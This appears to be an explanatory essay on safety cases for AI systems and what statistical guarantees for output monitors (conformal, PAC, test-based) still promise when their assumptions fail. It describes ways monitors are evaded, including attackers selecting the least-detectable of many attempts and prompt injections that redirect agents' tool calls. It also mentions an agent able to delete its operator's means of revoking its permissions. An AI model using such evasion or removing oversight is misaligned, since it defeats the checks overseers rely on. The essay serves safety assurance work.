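# What safety cases should promise when their own modeling assumptions turn out false

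## Safety cases and conditional guarantees

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, railways, offshore platforms and military equipment write them, especially in Britain, and a regulator or independent assessor reads them before the system may run. AI companies have begun to write them too. Many of the newer arguments rely on statistics. They measure a failure rate on past cases and use a theorem to extend that rate to future cases. The theorem holds only under certain assumptions, which may turn out to be false where the system is used. The question is then what the safety case still promises and what the system's operators should do.

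### Where the practice comes from

A much-cited definition of a safety case, from the British military's Defence Standard 00-56, requires a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe "for a specific application in a specific operating environment". The practice began in the nuclear industry. Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016), in *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, reviewed six British industries and found its history closely tied to accidents. The Windscale reactor fire of 1957 led to the Nuclear Installations Act of 1959 and its revision in 1965, which brought in site licences and, with them, safety cases. The offshore oil industry adopted them after the Piper Alpha explosion of 1988. Railway safety case regulations came in 1994, after the King's Cross fire and the Clapham derailment, while privatisation was splitting the network among many companies. The Ministry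 of Defence made safety cases part of its procurement standard in 1996. In aviation, safety cases are common for ground-based services, but aircraft certification does not require them.

These dates mark a change in who decides how to make a system safe. Under the older, prescriptive approach, the regulator wrote technical rules and the operator showed that it had followed them. Under the newer one, the regulator sets a goal and the operator has to argue that its system meets it. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons for the change: fixed rules lag behind the technology in a fast-changing industry, and the people who build and run a system are best placed to work out how to make it safe. Those people also have the most to gain from a favourable conclusion, which is why independent review has always been part of the scheme.

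Safety cases have a mixed record. Haddon-Cave (2017), the judge who had led the official review into the loss of a Nimrod military aircraft, described a safety case in which the aircraft was declared safe when it was not, and a wider culture of "paper safety". Sujan and colleagues found no empirical evidence that regulation through safety cases works better than regulation without them; industries adopted them because writing the reasoning down seems plainly better than leaving it implicit. That reason is fair but modest, and it supports safety cases only to the extent that readers can find the weak points in the written reasoning.

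Frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, are now adopting safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, the company-wide policies for managing severe risks, and that the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024. The paper criticises how the AI field has used safety cases so far. In established industries, a safety case accompanies a system from early design to decommissioning, whereas much of the AI work concentrates on the decision to deploy. An argument made only at release is poorly suited to handling an assumption that fails six months later.

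### Claims, arguments, evidence and what surrounds them

The British nuclear regulator, ONR, explains the basic vocabulary to its inspectors in *The Purpose, Scope, and Content of Safety Cases* (2022). A claim is a statement that can be shown to be true or false, for instance that nuclear fuel will remain an intact barrier to the release of fission products in normal operation and anticipated faults. Evidence is the facts offered in support of the claim, such as test results, calculations and operating records. The argument explains why those facts are enough to support the claim. Claims normally form a hierarchy, with a broad claim at the top and narrower ones beneath it, the lowest of which are supported directly by evidence.

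The scheme draws heavily on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who separated the facts a person appeals to from the general rule that justifies the step from those facts to the conclusion. Bishop, Bloomfield and Guerra build on this in *The future of goal-based assurance cases*. They sort arguments into deterministic ones (such as a formal proof), probabilistic ones and qualitative ones, and prefer them in that order, other things being equal. A statistical guarantee is hard to place in this ranking because it contains a proof, but the proof starts from premises about the world that are much less certain than the proof itself. People can easily mistake the certainty of the proof for certainty about the conclusion.

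Two further elements, context and assumption, set the conditions under which a claim applies. SCSC's *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021) is the reference work for a widely used way of drawing safety cases as diagrams, and it defines both. Context defines or limits the scope of a claim, such as the system, hazards and operating mode it covers. An assumption is "an intentionally unsubstantiated statement". An author who attaches an assumption to a claim asserts the claim only when the assumption is true. The assumption also applies to the entire argument below that claim, so the author doesn't have to repeat it.

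Stating a condition once, in an oval off to the side, keeps a safety case diagram readable, but it also makes the condition easy to lose. Someone can copy the claim into an executive summary or a slide for the board and leave out the condition.

### A monitor that misses at most 1%

Suppose a company runs an AI system and uses a monitor to screen its outputs. The monitor gives each output a suspicion score and blocks any that score at or above a threshold. A harmful output that scores below the threshold is a miss. Engineers score 999 outputs known to be harmful and set the threshold so that the monitor misses at most 9 of them. About 200 harmful outputs arrive each day. The safety case contains the sentence "The monitor will miss at most 1% of harmful outputs."

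In outline, the argument looks like this:

```
CLAIM        The monitor will miss at most 1% of harmful outputs.
  |
  |--- CONTEXT      This AI system, this monitor, this threshold.
  |--- ASSUMPTION   New harmful outputs are like the 999 old ones.
  |
ARGUMENT     A theorem carries the result on old cases
  |          over to the next case.
  |
EVIDENCE     Of 999 known harmful outputs, the monitor missed
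             no more than 9.
```

Nine misses in 999 is slightly under 1%. The margin allows for the new case, since counting it as a miss gives (9 + 1)/(999 + 1), or exactly 1%. A short proof from conformal risk control, a method for setting thresholds on past data, uses that fraction to guarantee an average miss rate of at most 1%. With 200 harmful outputs a day, the guarantee allows an average of two misses a day, or about 730 a year. Because two is an average, a day with four or five misses would not by itself contradict the guarantee.

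The argument depends on the line marked as an assumption, which it does not prove. This assumption is called exchangeability, and it means that the 999 old outputs and the new one were equally likely to appear in any order. It does not require the monitor to work well or harmful outputs to follow any particular pattern, but it does rule out a change in the source of the outputs between calibration and use.

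The set of possible worlds or data sources within which a guarantee has a proof is its model class. For the monitor, the model class contains every source that yields exchangeable harmful outputs. A world in which users change their habits over the summer generally lies outside it, and so does one in which somebody studies the monitor and learns to write around it. Call the model class *M*, and let *P* stand for whatever process really produces the outputs. What the engineers have established is then a conditional guarantee, a promise of the form "if these assumptions hold, the risk is at most this":

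If *P* belongs to *M*, the probability that the monitor misses the next harmful output is at most 0.01.

This probability covers the random draw of the 999 calibration cases as well as the new case. If *P* lies outside *M*, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply. The real miss rate could then be 0.3% or 40%, and the proof gives no reason to expect one over the other.

The safety case, however, leaves out the "if". "The monitor will miss at most 1% of harmful outputs" is an unconditional prediction, but the engineers have proved only the conditional statement and assumed the rest. By contrast, one of the sample top-level claims in ONR's guide is that it is safe to restart a reactor with its graphite in its current condition and to run it for a set number of years at normal power. That claim includes its conditions, so an operator who finds that the graphite has changed knows that the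 claim no longer applies.

### Two ways to lose a claim

In safety engineering, a defeater is a reason to doubt a claim or to doubt that the evidence supports it. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) lists incorrect assumptions among the common sources of defeaters. In its example, the safety case for a small drone claims that it can fly safely in current winds, unless it meets unexpected wind shear or turbulence higher up.

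The term comes from philosophy, as does the most useful distinction within it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* recounts that John Pollock separated rebutting defeaters, which give a reason to believe that the conclusion is false, from undercutting defeaters, which attack the link between the premises and the conclusion. Suppose a wall looks red. If a trustworthy friend says it is white, that report is a rebutting defeater. The discovery that a red lamp is shining on the wall is an undercutting defeater. Red walls also look red under red light, so the lamp is no evidence that the wall is some other colour, but it means that looking at the wall is no longer a way to find out.

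Both kinds can arise with the monitor. Suppose staff read a full day's outputs by hand and find 200 harmful ones, of which the monitor passed 12. That 6% miss rate rebuts the claim. It is also evidence against the assumption, because the theorem is valid, so a miss rate far above what it allows means either extraordinary bad luck or a false premise. Suppose instead that staff learn that all 999 calibration outputs came from an earlier version of the AI system. The claim has then lost its support, because the evidence concerned a different source of outputs. This is true even though nobody has observed an excess miss, and the current version may even be easier to monitor than the old one.

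*Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) divides the second group further into undermining defeaters, which make the evidence itself unreliable (for instance, the labels on the 999 outputs were wrong), and undercutting defeaters, which expose a flaw in the inference. For the reader of a safety case, the effect is much the same, because both leave the claim unsupported. The vocabulary is not settled. In its guidance on challenging an argument, SCSC uses "undercutting" for a challenge that brings in new facts and "rebuttal" for one that brings a supported counter-argument, and it concedes that another part of the same standard uses the words differently. The important distinction is between defeaters that contradict the claim and defeaters that remove its support.

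An undercutting defeater is easier to dismiss in practice. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) puts the burden of proof on the developer, so a system counts as unsafe unless a convincing argument shows otherwise. Losing the argument is therefore enough to lose the claim. A manager who hears that the calibration data are out of date can truthfully reply that nothing shows the monitor to be failing, but that would be a good reply only if systems were presumed safe. Undercutting defeaters also often appear early. The hand count of 12 misses became possible only after 12 harmful outputs had got through, whereas the change of version was known on the day it happened.

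*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats a safety case as incomplete until its authors have either dismissed each potential defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt. By that standard, authors who write "we assume exchangeability" have accepted a doubt without saying how large it is.

### What the sentence leaves open

Stating the guarantee's condition explicitly is a start, but four questions remain. One is what the condition requires. "Exchangeable" has a precise meaning, but few operators could check it against a log file. For the monitor, the condition would have to specify at least that the AI system's version, the mix of users and tasks, and the labellers' definition of harm stay the same, and that nobody is adapting to the monitor. It also has to cover how the 999 harmful outputs were identified. If people found them because they were easy to spot,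 the calibration set is missing the hard ones, and the assumption was false from the start.

Someone then has to check the assumption. The consultancy Adelard notes in the documentation for its safety-case software that an explicit assumption may mark a matter for another party to address. That is reasonable as long as the other party knows. ONR tells its inspectors to ask whether the case documents and justifies all its relevant assumptions, and where the boundary of its control lies. The engineers who calibrated the monitor saw only the old data, and the staff who run it see mainly what it blocks. The outputs it misses look like ordinary traffic to both groups unless someone is assigned to sample what it lets through.

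A third question is how much of the claim survives when the assumption fails. SCSC works through a case in which three separate lines of support back one claim. It argues that if one line fails, the claim may still hold in a weaker form, with experts judging how far the effects spread. The monitor's claim has only one line of support. Without exchangeability or another argument prepared in advance, the safety case is compatible with anything from zero to 200 misses a day. A small departure from the assumption might well do only small harm, but that would need a separate proof.

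The last part of a conditional guarantee specifies what people and systems will do once they find, or suspect, that the assumption is false. They might lower the threshold and accept more false alarms, send doubtful outputs to a person, or stop the AI system altogether. Each option has drawbacks that will make somebody reluctant to take it when the time comes. Gohar and colleagues want the record of every unresolved defeater to include monitoring arrangements and triggers for reviewing it. Buhl and colleagues include such a trigger in their sketch of a frontier AI safety case, which allows for a set amount of improvement in the model after release and requires a new case once the model has improved by that amount. The sentence about the monitor includes no such trigger, so the threshold would stay the same while 200 harmful outputs a day kept arriving.

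## What conformal, PAC and test-based guarantees assume

The 1% in the monitor's safety case comes from a count of past misses and a theorem that extends that count to future outputs. Other theorems give 1.6% or about 5% from the same 999 outputs, because they guarantee different things under different assumptions. The proofs are short, and following them is the easiest way to see where each assumption is used.

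### The ranking argument

Vladimir Vovk and his collaborators began to develop conformal prediction in the late 1990s. In its usual form, it turns a model's prediction into a set of candidate answers, such as a shortlist of diagnoses, that contains the true answer at a chosen rate, say 90%. Statisticians call that rate coverage. The method needs a score for how strange each case looks, and a common choice is the gap between the predicted value and the true one (Prinster, Han and colleagues, *WATCH*, 2025).

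The proof uses only the order of the scores. If the outputs are exchangeable, the score of the next harmful output is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places when it is ranked with the monitor's 999 calibration scores. The engineers set the threshold at the tenth-lowest calibration score, which leaves nine calibration outputs below it. The new output gets past the monitor only if it also scores below the threshold, which puts it in one of the ten lowest places. The chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. Tied scores can only make this chance smaller.

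Exchangeability is needed for only one step, the claim that the new output is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. A less obvious assumption is that the engineers finished building the monitor before they looked at the 999 outputs. If they had trained it on those outputs, it would probably score them higher than it scores new ones, and new outputs would then land in the lowest places more than 1% of the time.

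The proof does not depend on how good the monitor is. A monitor that scored outputs at random would also miss only 1% of harmful outputs, but only by blocking 99% of all outputs, harmful or not. A coverage guarantee is therefore not evidence that a monitor can tell harmful outputs from harmless ones.

### From misses to losses

Some misses matter more than others. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, extended the method to any loss that has a ceiling and never rises as the system becomes more cautious. A company might count 1 for a missed set of weapon instructions and 0.1 for a missed insult. The engineers then choose the least cautious threshold that satisfies

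(sum of calibration losses + *B*) / (*n* + 1) ≤ target,

where *n* is the number of calibration cases and *B* is the largest loss that one case can cause. If every miss counts as 1, then *B* is 1 and nine misses give (9 + 1)/1,000 = 1%. Ten misses would give 1.1%, so the engineers would have to lower the threshold.

The proof compares the engineers with an imaginary onlooker who can already see the new case. The onlooker picks the least cautious threshold at which the average loss over all 1,000 cases, including the new one, meets the target. The engineers can't see the new case, so they assume its loss is the maximum, *B*, which requires the loss to be bounded. This makes their threshold at least as cautious as the onlooker's. Extra caution never raises a loss, so the new case's loss is no higher at their threshold than at the onlooker's. The onlooker's threshold depends on the 1,000 cases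 but not on their order. Under exchangeability, each case was equally likely to come last, so the expected loss of the new case at the onlooker's threshold is the average over all 1,000, which meets the target.

The assumption that more caution never increases the loss is easy to overlook, and it can fail. Suppose the monitor sends the outputs it flags to human reviewers for a final decision. Lowering the threshold sends them more outputs, and at some point tired reviewers start approving harmful ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that when losses can rise with caution, the expected loss under their rule can come arbitrarily close to the maximum, whatever the target. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) explains that the assumption matters because it makes the chosen threshold stable, and that other stable procedures can still have a guarantee without it if someone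 can bound their instability.

The simple rule also assumes that there is only one adjustable setting. *CARE* (2026), a safety layer for medical summaries, uses the rule to limit invented content, where one threshold is enough. To limit omissions, the system has to choose two settings together. Pairs of settings have no single "least cautious" choice, so it uses a different procedure that tests candidate settings in a fixed order.

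### What the average covers

The guaranteed rate is an average over kinds of case as well as over days. If one category makes up 5% of harmful outputs, the monitor could miss 20% of that category and nothing else, and the overall miss rate would still be 1%. That 1% doesn't limit the miss rate for a user whose requests fall mainly in that category.

A 1% promise for every kind of case would be better, but *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that exact coverage conditional on the case is generally impossible with a finite sample. Engineers can instead calibrate separately for a few groups named in advance. The rule then applies within each group, so a group with *n* calibration cases cannot support a target below 1/(*n* + 1). The rare categories are often the dangerous ones, and a 1% promise for ten categories needs at least 99 harmful examples of each.

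Readers of a safety case are most likely to miss the remaining average. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) says that the expectation is taken over the calibration data as well as the new case. In one experiment by Angelopoulos and colleagues, an image model had to mark the pixels that belonged to gut polyps and miss no more than 10% of them on average. Over 1,000 random divisions of the data into calibration and test images, the mean miss rate was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points. The mean met the target, but many individual divisions must have exceeded it. This matters because a company calibrates once and uses the threshold from that single calibration.

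### A bound for the calibration set in hand

A PAC ("probably approximately correct") bound addresses that concern. It puts the true error rate below a stated value, with high probability over the draw of the sample. Suppose first that the engineers had fixed the threshold before seeing the 999 outputs, and the monitor then missed nine. For each possible true miss rate, they can calculate how often a sample of 999 would show nine or fewer misses. At a true rate of 1%, this would happen about 46% of the time. At 1.57% it would happen only 5% of the time, and at higher rates less often. The engineers therefore rule out rates above 1.57% and state with 95% confidence that the true miss rate is below about 1.6%.

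In fact they did use the 999 outputs to place the threshold. Gao (2026) works out this case for false alarms in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, and the same mathematics applies to misses. If the threshold sits at the tenth-lowest of 999 independent scores, the true miss rate follows a Beta distribution with parameters 10 and 990. Its mean is 1% and its 95th percentile is again about 1.6%. The conformal guarantee is the mean of this distribution, and the PAC bound is a point far out in its upper tail.

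If 1,000 companies each calibrate a monitor this way on their own 999 outputs, their average miss rate is 1%, as the conformal theorem guarantees. But nearly half of the monitors miss more than 1%, and about 50 miss more than 1.57%. An unlucky company's rate stays high no matter how long it runs the monitor. At 200 harmful outputs a day, a 1.57% miss rate means about 1,150 misses a year, compared with 730 at 1%. To promise 1% with 95% confidence, engineers must lower the threshold until the monitor misses at most four of the 999 outputs, which causes more false alarms.

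Gao points out that the higher-confidence bound requires the calibration cases to be independent, not just exchangeable. Suppose the 999 outputs came from about 100 prompts, with roughly ten near-copies from each. The effective sample size is then closer to 100, and the 1.6% bound is too low. The minimum sample is also larger. For a 1% target, the conformal rule can set a usable threshold with 99 harmful outputs, whereas a bound with 95% confidence needs 299, with none missed.

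The choice of formula also affects the result. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, compares several bounds, of which the simplest, named after the statistician Wassily Hoeffding, adds a margin to the observed rate:

true rate ≤ observed rate + √(ln(2/δ) / 2*n*), with probability at least 1 − δ.

For nine misses in 999 and δ = 0.05, this gives 0.9% + 4.3%, or about 5.2%. That is more than three times the exact figure for the same data and confidence, because Hoeffding's formula doesn't account for the low variance of rare events. A difference between two safety cases' headline bounds may therefore come from the formulas used to calculate them.

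### Thousands of tests without a failure

Safety engineers used a simpler version of this reasoning long before conformal methods existed. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of software that must act on demand, such as a reactor's protection system. If the software handles 4,602 test demands without a failure, testers can claim with 99% confidence that it fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 demands.

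If the software failed on 1 demand in 1,000, its chance of handling 4,602 independent demands without failure would be 0.999^4,602, or almost exactly 1%. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be lower. Bishop and colleagues go a little further and give a probability of only 0.01 that the software's true failure rate is worse than 1 in 1,000. Because that claim is about this particular software, it also requires a starting belief about how reliable such software tends to be. If every failure probability from 0 to 1 is considered equally likely beforehand, the claim requires exactly 4,602 demands without failure.

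They state two further assumptions. The first is that the testers have a perfect "oracle", a way of judging results that reports a failure if and only if one occurred. If the oracle detects only a random half of failures, the same clean record supports a bound of 1 in 500. If it misses some kind of failure entirely, perhaps because its designers and the software's designers both misread the specification, the record supports no bound for that kind.

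The testers must also select each test with the same probability it has in real use. Suppose 1% of real demands are of a type that the tests never include, and the software fails on all of them. It will pass any number of tests and then fail on 1 in 100 real demands, ten times the claimed limit. More tests of the same kind will raise the stated confidence without revealing the problem.

Claiming a failure probability ten times lower requires ten times as many tests. To support a claim of at most one failure in 10,000 demands with 99% confidence, a system must pass about 46,000 tests without a failure. That failure rate was the original requirement for the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in England, and experts in the early 1990s could not agree that the evidence supported it. A review of the whole plant found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because a simpler hardware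 system backed up the software. Extensive representative testing later supported that weaker figure with high confidence. Some flight-critical systems are required to have a failure probability of at most one in a billion per hour. Supporting that by failure-free testing alone, at 99% confidence, would take 4.6 billion hours, or about 525,000 years.

### How the assumptions fail in use

The most common failure is a change in the people who use the system. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) studied models that predict chronic kidney disease, with conformal sets designed to contain the right answer 90% of the time. On patients from a different source, the sets contained it only 22% to 25% of the time. Some changes are harmless. Prinster and colleagues give the example of a tool that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening infection.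 A shift towards young adults does no harm if the training data cover them well and their risk is easy to predict, but a much older population, or a new microbe that is severe in children, would make the tool unreliable. Exchangeability fails in all three cases, so the theorem can't be used to tell which changes are harmful.

Kotte tested the same procedure with and without a change of data. Language models extracted names from text, answered questions and classified inputs, and the procedure withheld answers below a confidence threshold to keep the error rate under a target. When calibration and test cases came from the same dataset, 261 thresholds passed the simplest bound over five random splits, and one of them exceeded its target in testing. When thresholds were applied to a different dataset from the one used for calibration, 14 of 16 exceeded a 10% target. This is partly because the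 new datasets were harder, with error rates between 40% and 84% before any answers were withheld. Still, the calibration data and results would not have warned an operator of the difference.

An adversary can break exchangeability on purpose. Suppose an attacker can see the monitor's scores, writes 100 versions of a harmful request, and keeps the one whose output scores lowest. If each version has an independent 1% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 63% of the time. Each output may look like the calibration outputs on its own, but selecting among them destroys exchangeability. *ConfGuard* (Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar, 2026) reports a similar effect in a maintenance system for simulated aircraft engines. A standard outlier detector caught a fixed attack on the sensor data every time, but an attacker who knew the detector's threshold and stayed under it got false alarms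 past it on 50.4% of the readings from healthy engines.

The system's own actions can do the same damage without an attacker. Suppose staff review only the outputs that the monitor blocks, and every month the engineers recalibrate on 999 harmful outputs from that reviewed set. All of them scored at or above the old threshold, because the monitor did not block anything below it. The rule permits nine misses, so the threshold goes up. After a year of this the true miss rate is about 12%, although every recalibration gave a rate of 1% and the source of harmful outputs never changed. Systems that keep learning while they run raise a related problem. Khosravi (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, notes that conformal methods calibrated in advance need exchangeable data, and a stream of data from a continually updated model is not exchangeable.

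Labels also introduce errors. Suppose the people who assembled the calibration set overlooked 20 harmful outputs because the harm was subtle, and the monitor gave those 20 low scores for the same reason. The monitor has then missed 29 of 1,019 harmful outputs, or 2.8%, nearly three times the figure in the safety case. The opposite mistake is safer, because harmless outputs labelled harmful tend to score low and count as misses, which pushes the engineers towards a more cautious threshold. The dangerous errors are those that people and the monitor share, because the count of misses leaves them out.

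Reusing calibration data to choose among monitor designs also undermines the guarantee. The proofs allow engineers to choose a threshold using the 999 outputs, but they require the scoring method to be chosen without those outputs. Suppose a team tests 20 designs on them, each with a fixed threshold and a true miss rate of 1.5% of harmful outputs. Each design has about a 7% chance of showing nine or fewer misses. If the designs err independently, there is roughly a three in four chance that at least one will do so, and the team will pick that one and report success. Kotte's remedy is to fit the scoring method on separate data and test thresholds in a fixed order, stopping at the first failure. This depends on the team's discipline as well as the mathematics, because readers of the final safety case see only the chosen design.

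### Counting the wrong unit

Whoever writes a safety case has to choose the unit to which each of these guarantees applies. The monitor's guarantee is stated per output. A user who makes ten attempts, each with an independent 1% chance of getting a harmful output past the monitor, has a 9.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If one such output is enough to do the harm, the relevant unit is the user or the incident, and 1% per output understates the risk almost tenfold.

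Gao describes the same effect for false alarms in AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling software tools. A monitor with a 5% false-alarm rate per attempt will raise at least one false alarm in 40% of tasks that take ten independent attempts. If the attempts are not independent, the figure can be anywhere between 5% and 50%, and per-attempt data alone, however much is collected, is not enough to determine where in that range it falls.

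Gao therefore calibrated on whole tasks of ten attempts each. The monitors used an agent's internal activity, measured just after it read a document with a planted instruction, to predict whether it would obey. Gao set one monitor's threshold on 100 calibration tasks to keep false alarms within 10%, with a 95% upper bound of 8.9%. On new tasks it raised false alarms in 14 of 75, or 18.7%, and two other versions reached 20%. If the new tasks had resembled the old ones, the probability of false alarms on 14 or more would have been below 0.2%. So the tasks differed, even though they came from the same benchmark and the code and threshold were unchanged. Calibrating on whole tasks is necessary for the guarantee, but it does not ensure that new tasks resemble the old ones.

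*ConfGuard* extends the argument about units to the whole life of a machine. An AI agent reads sensor data from an engine, receives a prediction of how many cycles of use remain, and orders maintenance. A monitor compares each prediction with those it recently accepted for the same engine, since remaining life should not rise or suddenly collapse, and passes implausible ones to a person. Each window of data covers 30 cycles and shares 29 of them with the next, so the windows are far from independent. The monitor also excludes rejected windows from the history it uses to judge later ones, so a single mistaken rejection can leave that history out of date and cause a run of further mistaken rejections.

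Arunkumar and colleagues first calibrated as if windows were exchangeable, with a target of 5% false alarms. A version of the monitor that looked back over five accepted predictions escalated 14% of clean windows, and for the worst-affected tenth of engines it escalated about a third of their windows or more. They then treated each engine's whole history as one case and defined the loss as the share of its windows wrongly escalated. Because accepting one more prediction changes all the later comparisons, a looser threshold does not always mean fewer false alarms. They therefore assigned each threshold the worst loss at that setting or any looser one, so that the loss never rises as the threshold loosens, as the proof requires. The false-alarm rate fell to 3.4%.

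The drawback is the sample size. The 100 test engines supplied 10,196 windows but only 100 histories, which Arunkumar and colleagues split in half, testing the threshold set on each half against the other. Each half's 50 histories were enough for a 5% target, which requires 19, but not for a 1% target, which requires 99. With too few histories, the rule falls back on its safest setting, which for false alarms is a monitor that never escalates anything. A safety case could truthfully report that this monitor met its 1% target, even though it would do nothing to stop an attacker.

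That result also shows that the guarantee limits false alarms on clean data but not missed attacks. The limit applies to the average over engines, so an individual engine can have a much higher false-alarm rate. It still holds only if future engines resemble the calibration engines in their whole histories, which is hard to check with 50 examples. In a simulation that calibrated on one pattern of wear and deployed on another, the average false-alarm rate was 4.0%, still under 5%, but one run in ten reached 6.1%.

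### A 2% budget under changed conditions

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) measures how much such guarantees weaken when conditions change. It studies tool calls, the structured instructions an AI agent uses to send an email or make a payment. Each call has several fields, some more important than others. A document the agent reads may legitimately influence the body of an email, but it should not determine the recipient. In a prompt injection attack, hidden text in the document sets the recipient. The paper counts a violation when untrusted text has changed a field against the user's wishes and the safeguard lets the change through.

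Researchers replayed recorded runs of six language models under attack and randomly split the recordings into calibration and test sets 20 times. Most safeguards of this type set one threshold for all fields, so an acceptable average can hide a high violation rate in a few fields, even when the data haven't shifted. Fields that name a recipient or an account made up about 12% of the total, so a 1% limit over all fields would allow violations in about 8% of these fields. In a second benchmark, a safeguard with a 10% overall limit had a 2.9% violation rate overall but let through every attacked recipient or account field. The alternative is to group fields by role (recipient, credential, command, message content) and calibrate a threshold for each group.

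To test changed conditions, they kept the thresholds fixed and used eight new combinations of attack and model, with a 2% violation budget for the recipient and account fields. The averages over the 20 divisions were as follows.

| Threshold, frozen after calibration | Conditions within the 2% budget | Worst violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| One fixed threshold for all fields | 65.6% | 2.9% |
| One conformal threshold for all fields | 57.5% | 5.2% |
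| A fixed threshold for each role | 100% | 0.0% |
| A conformal threshold for each role | 100% | 0.0% |

The single conformal threshold exceeded the budget in more than two-fifths of the conditions, by a factor of up to 2.6. Some of the excess probably comes from averaging over fields rather than from the change in conditions, because the study gives its whole-call safeguards an overall budget of 10%. Against attackers who chose the least detectable of several successful injections, a fixed threshold without a conformal guarantee allowed between 3.6% and 6.5%. When the attacker's planted value no longer appeared word for word in the content the agent read, a frozen threshold averaged 4.8% and reached 60% in the worst case.

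The role-based thresholds had a perfect record in the new conditions, but no theorem covered them there, so Rahman and colleagues call the result empirical compliance and not a certificate. The conformal calculation added nothing to that record, since fixed thresholds for each role did equally well. It did help once they recalibrated on data from the new conditions, where the conformal version met the budget 97.5% of the time and the fixed one 89.4%. Much of the safety came from strictness. The role-based conformal safeguard blocked or altered 30.6% of legitimate fields, and when it rejected every call it had flagged, the agents completed 9.9% of their tasks, compared with 35.1% when they had no safeguard. Those figures come from recordings, in which an agent cannot respond to a refusal. A live agent might try again with different wording, and the safeguard would then face a sequence of attempts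 that its calibration had counted as separate fields.

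## How a safety claim should state its scope

All the guarantees described so far have the form "if assumption A holds, the risk is at most R". In standard logic, such a statement is false only when A is true and the risk exceeds R. If A is false, the statement is true however high the risk is, which logicians call vacuous truth.

Suppose some users of the monitored AI system learn to phrase requests so that harmful outputs get low suspicion scores, and the monitor begins to miss 40% of harmful outputs, or 80 a day. The new outputs are no longer exchangeable with the 999 old ones. The company promised an average miss rate of at most 1% if they were exchangeable, so it has still kept its promise.

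*AI Alignment as a Systems Problem* (Gopinath, 2026), a paper on verifying teams of AI agents, describes a worse problem, in which the assumptions contradict one another. In classical logic, any conclusion follows from a contradiction, so a safety case with inconsistent assumptions can contain a valid proof that the risk is zero. The contradiction may be hard to see. In Gopinath's example, a system's designers promise that its operator can withdraw an agent's permissions at any time, but one of the interface rules lets the agent delete every route for withdrawing them. Authors can rule out contradictions by describing one possible situation in which all their assumptions hold at once. They still have to show that the real system is in such a situation.

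Vacuous truth also gives authors a bad incentive. Every added assumption makes a conditional claim easier to prove, because the proof has fewer situations to cover. If tests show that the monitor misses 6% of harmful outputs in French, the engineers can improve the monitor, or they can add the assumption that all outputs are in English. Either step makes the claim defensible again, but adding the assumption is much faster.

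### When a conditional promise is enough

Many conditional promises work well. A 20-tonne weight limit on a bridge gives no assurance to the driver of a 30-tonne lorry, but it isn't evasive. The engineers have stated the condition, the driver can find out what the lorry weighs, the law makes the driver responsible for knowing, and there is usually another road. An argument that a conditional promise is enough for an AI system needs the same four premises: the safety case states its assumptions, they can be checked, a particular person is responsible for checking them, and the people who rely on the system can act on the result. If all four are true, a failed assumption leads to a warning and a change in use, and the lapsed promise does little damage.

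The first premise often fails in software. *Software for Dependable Systems* (National Research Council, 2007) observes that specifications sometimes do not describe the environment they assume. It judges the resulting failures far more common, and often far more serious, than those due to simple coding errors. One of its examples is guidance software that was dependable in the Ariane 4 rocket. Engineers reused it in the Ariane 5, which gained horizontal speed much faster after launch. The software's assumptions about its flight no longer held, and the first Ariane 5 broke up within a minute of lift-off in 1996.

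Some assumptions are easier to check than others. An operator can confirm a software version in seconds, but no one can confirm exchangeability from data, because a test can only fail to find evidence against it. Users' intentions are even harder to check. Gopinath thinks it would be too much to demand that current observations settle every assumption, and says that the unobservable ones need outside justification, a conservative bound or a weaker claim. Evidence that an assumption held at one check also does not show that it held until the next. If staff check weekly and the miss rate jumps to 40% just after a check, the monitor will pass 560 harmful outputs before the next one.

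When an assumption involves more than one organisation, often none of them takes responsibility for checking it. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that many AI applications depend on a model that another company maintains and may update without notice. The monitor's engineers assumed the version was fixed, but the supplier may never have promised that. Assumptions about staff raise a similar problem. The National Research Council's committee argued that if a system is dependable only when people act in certain ways, those people are part of the system, and the evidence should include an estimate of how likely they are to act that way. For example, a safety case may assume that reviewers read every flagged output, but few safety cases estimate how likely that is.

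The fourth premise is weakest when the public is at risk. The committee noted that users are typically unaware of a system's limitations and cannot always detect changes that undermine it. They may also have no access to the safety case. UL 4600, a standard for the safety cases of autonomous vehicles, does not require developers to show the case to the public, according to *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, and an assessment report gives the degree of conformity but not the case's contents. A pedestrian therefore has no reliable way to learn that a truck's safety case excludes fog. Similarly, someone harmed by an AI system's output may never have used the system.

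A conditional promise is therefore adequate between a supplier and an expert operator who can see and control the conditions. Where the people at risk cannot, the company has to add a promise about its own conduct, which can be unconditional. It can undertake to check the assumption on a stated schedule, and to make a stated change whenever the assumption is false or in doubt. The full commitment then has two halves:

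(if A holds, the risk is at most *r*) and (if A is false or unknown, the operator does *R*).

Here *R* is the fallback. The company now breaks its promise if *A* is false and it fails to do *R*. Gopinath adds that the case for *R* must not depend on the assumption whose failure triggers *R*.

### The parts of a scoped claim

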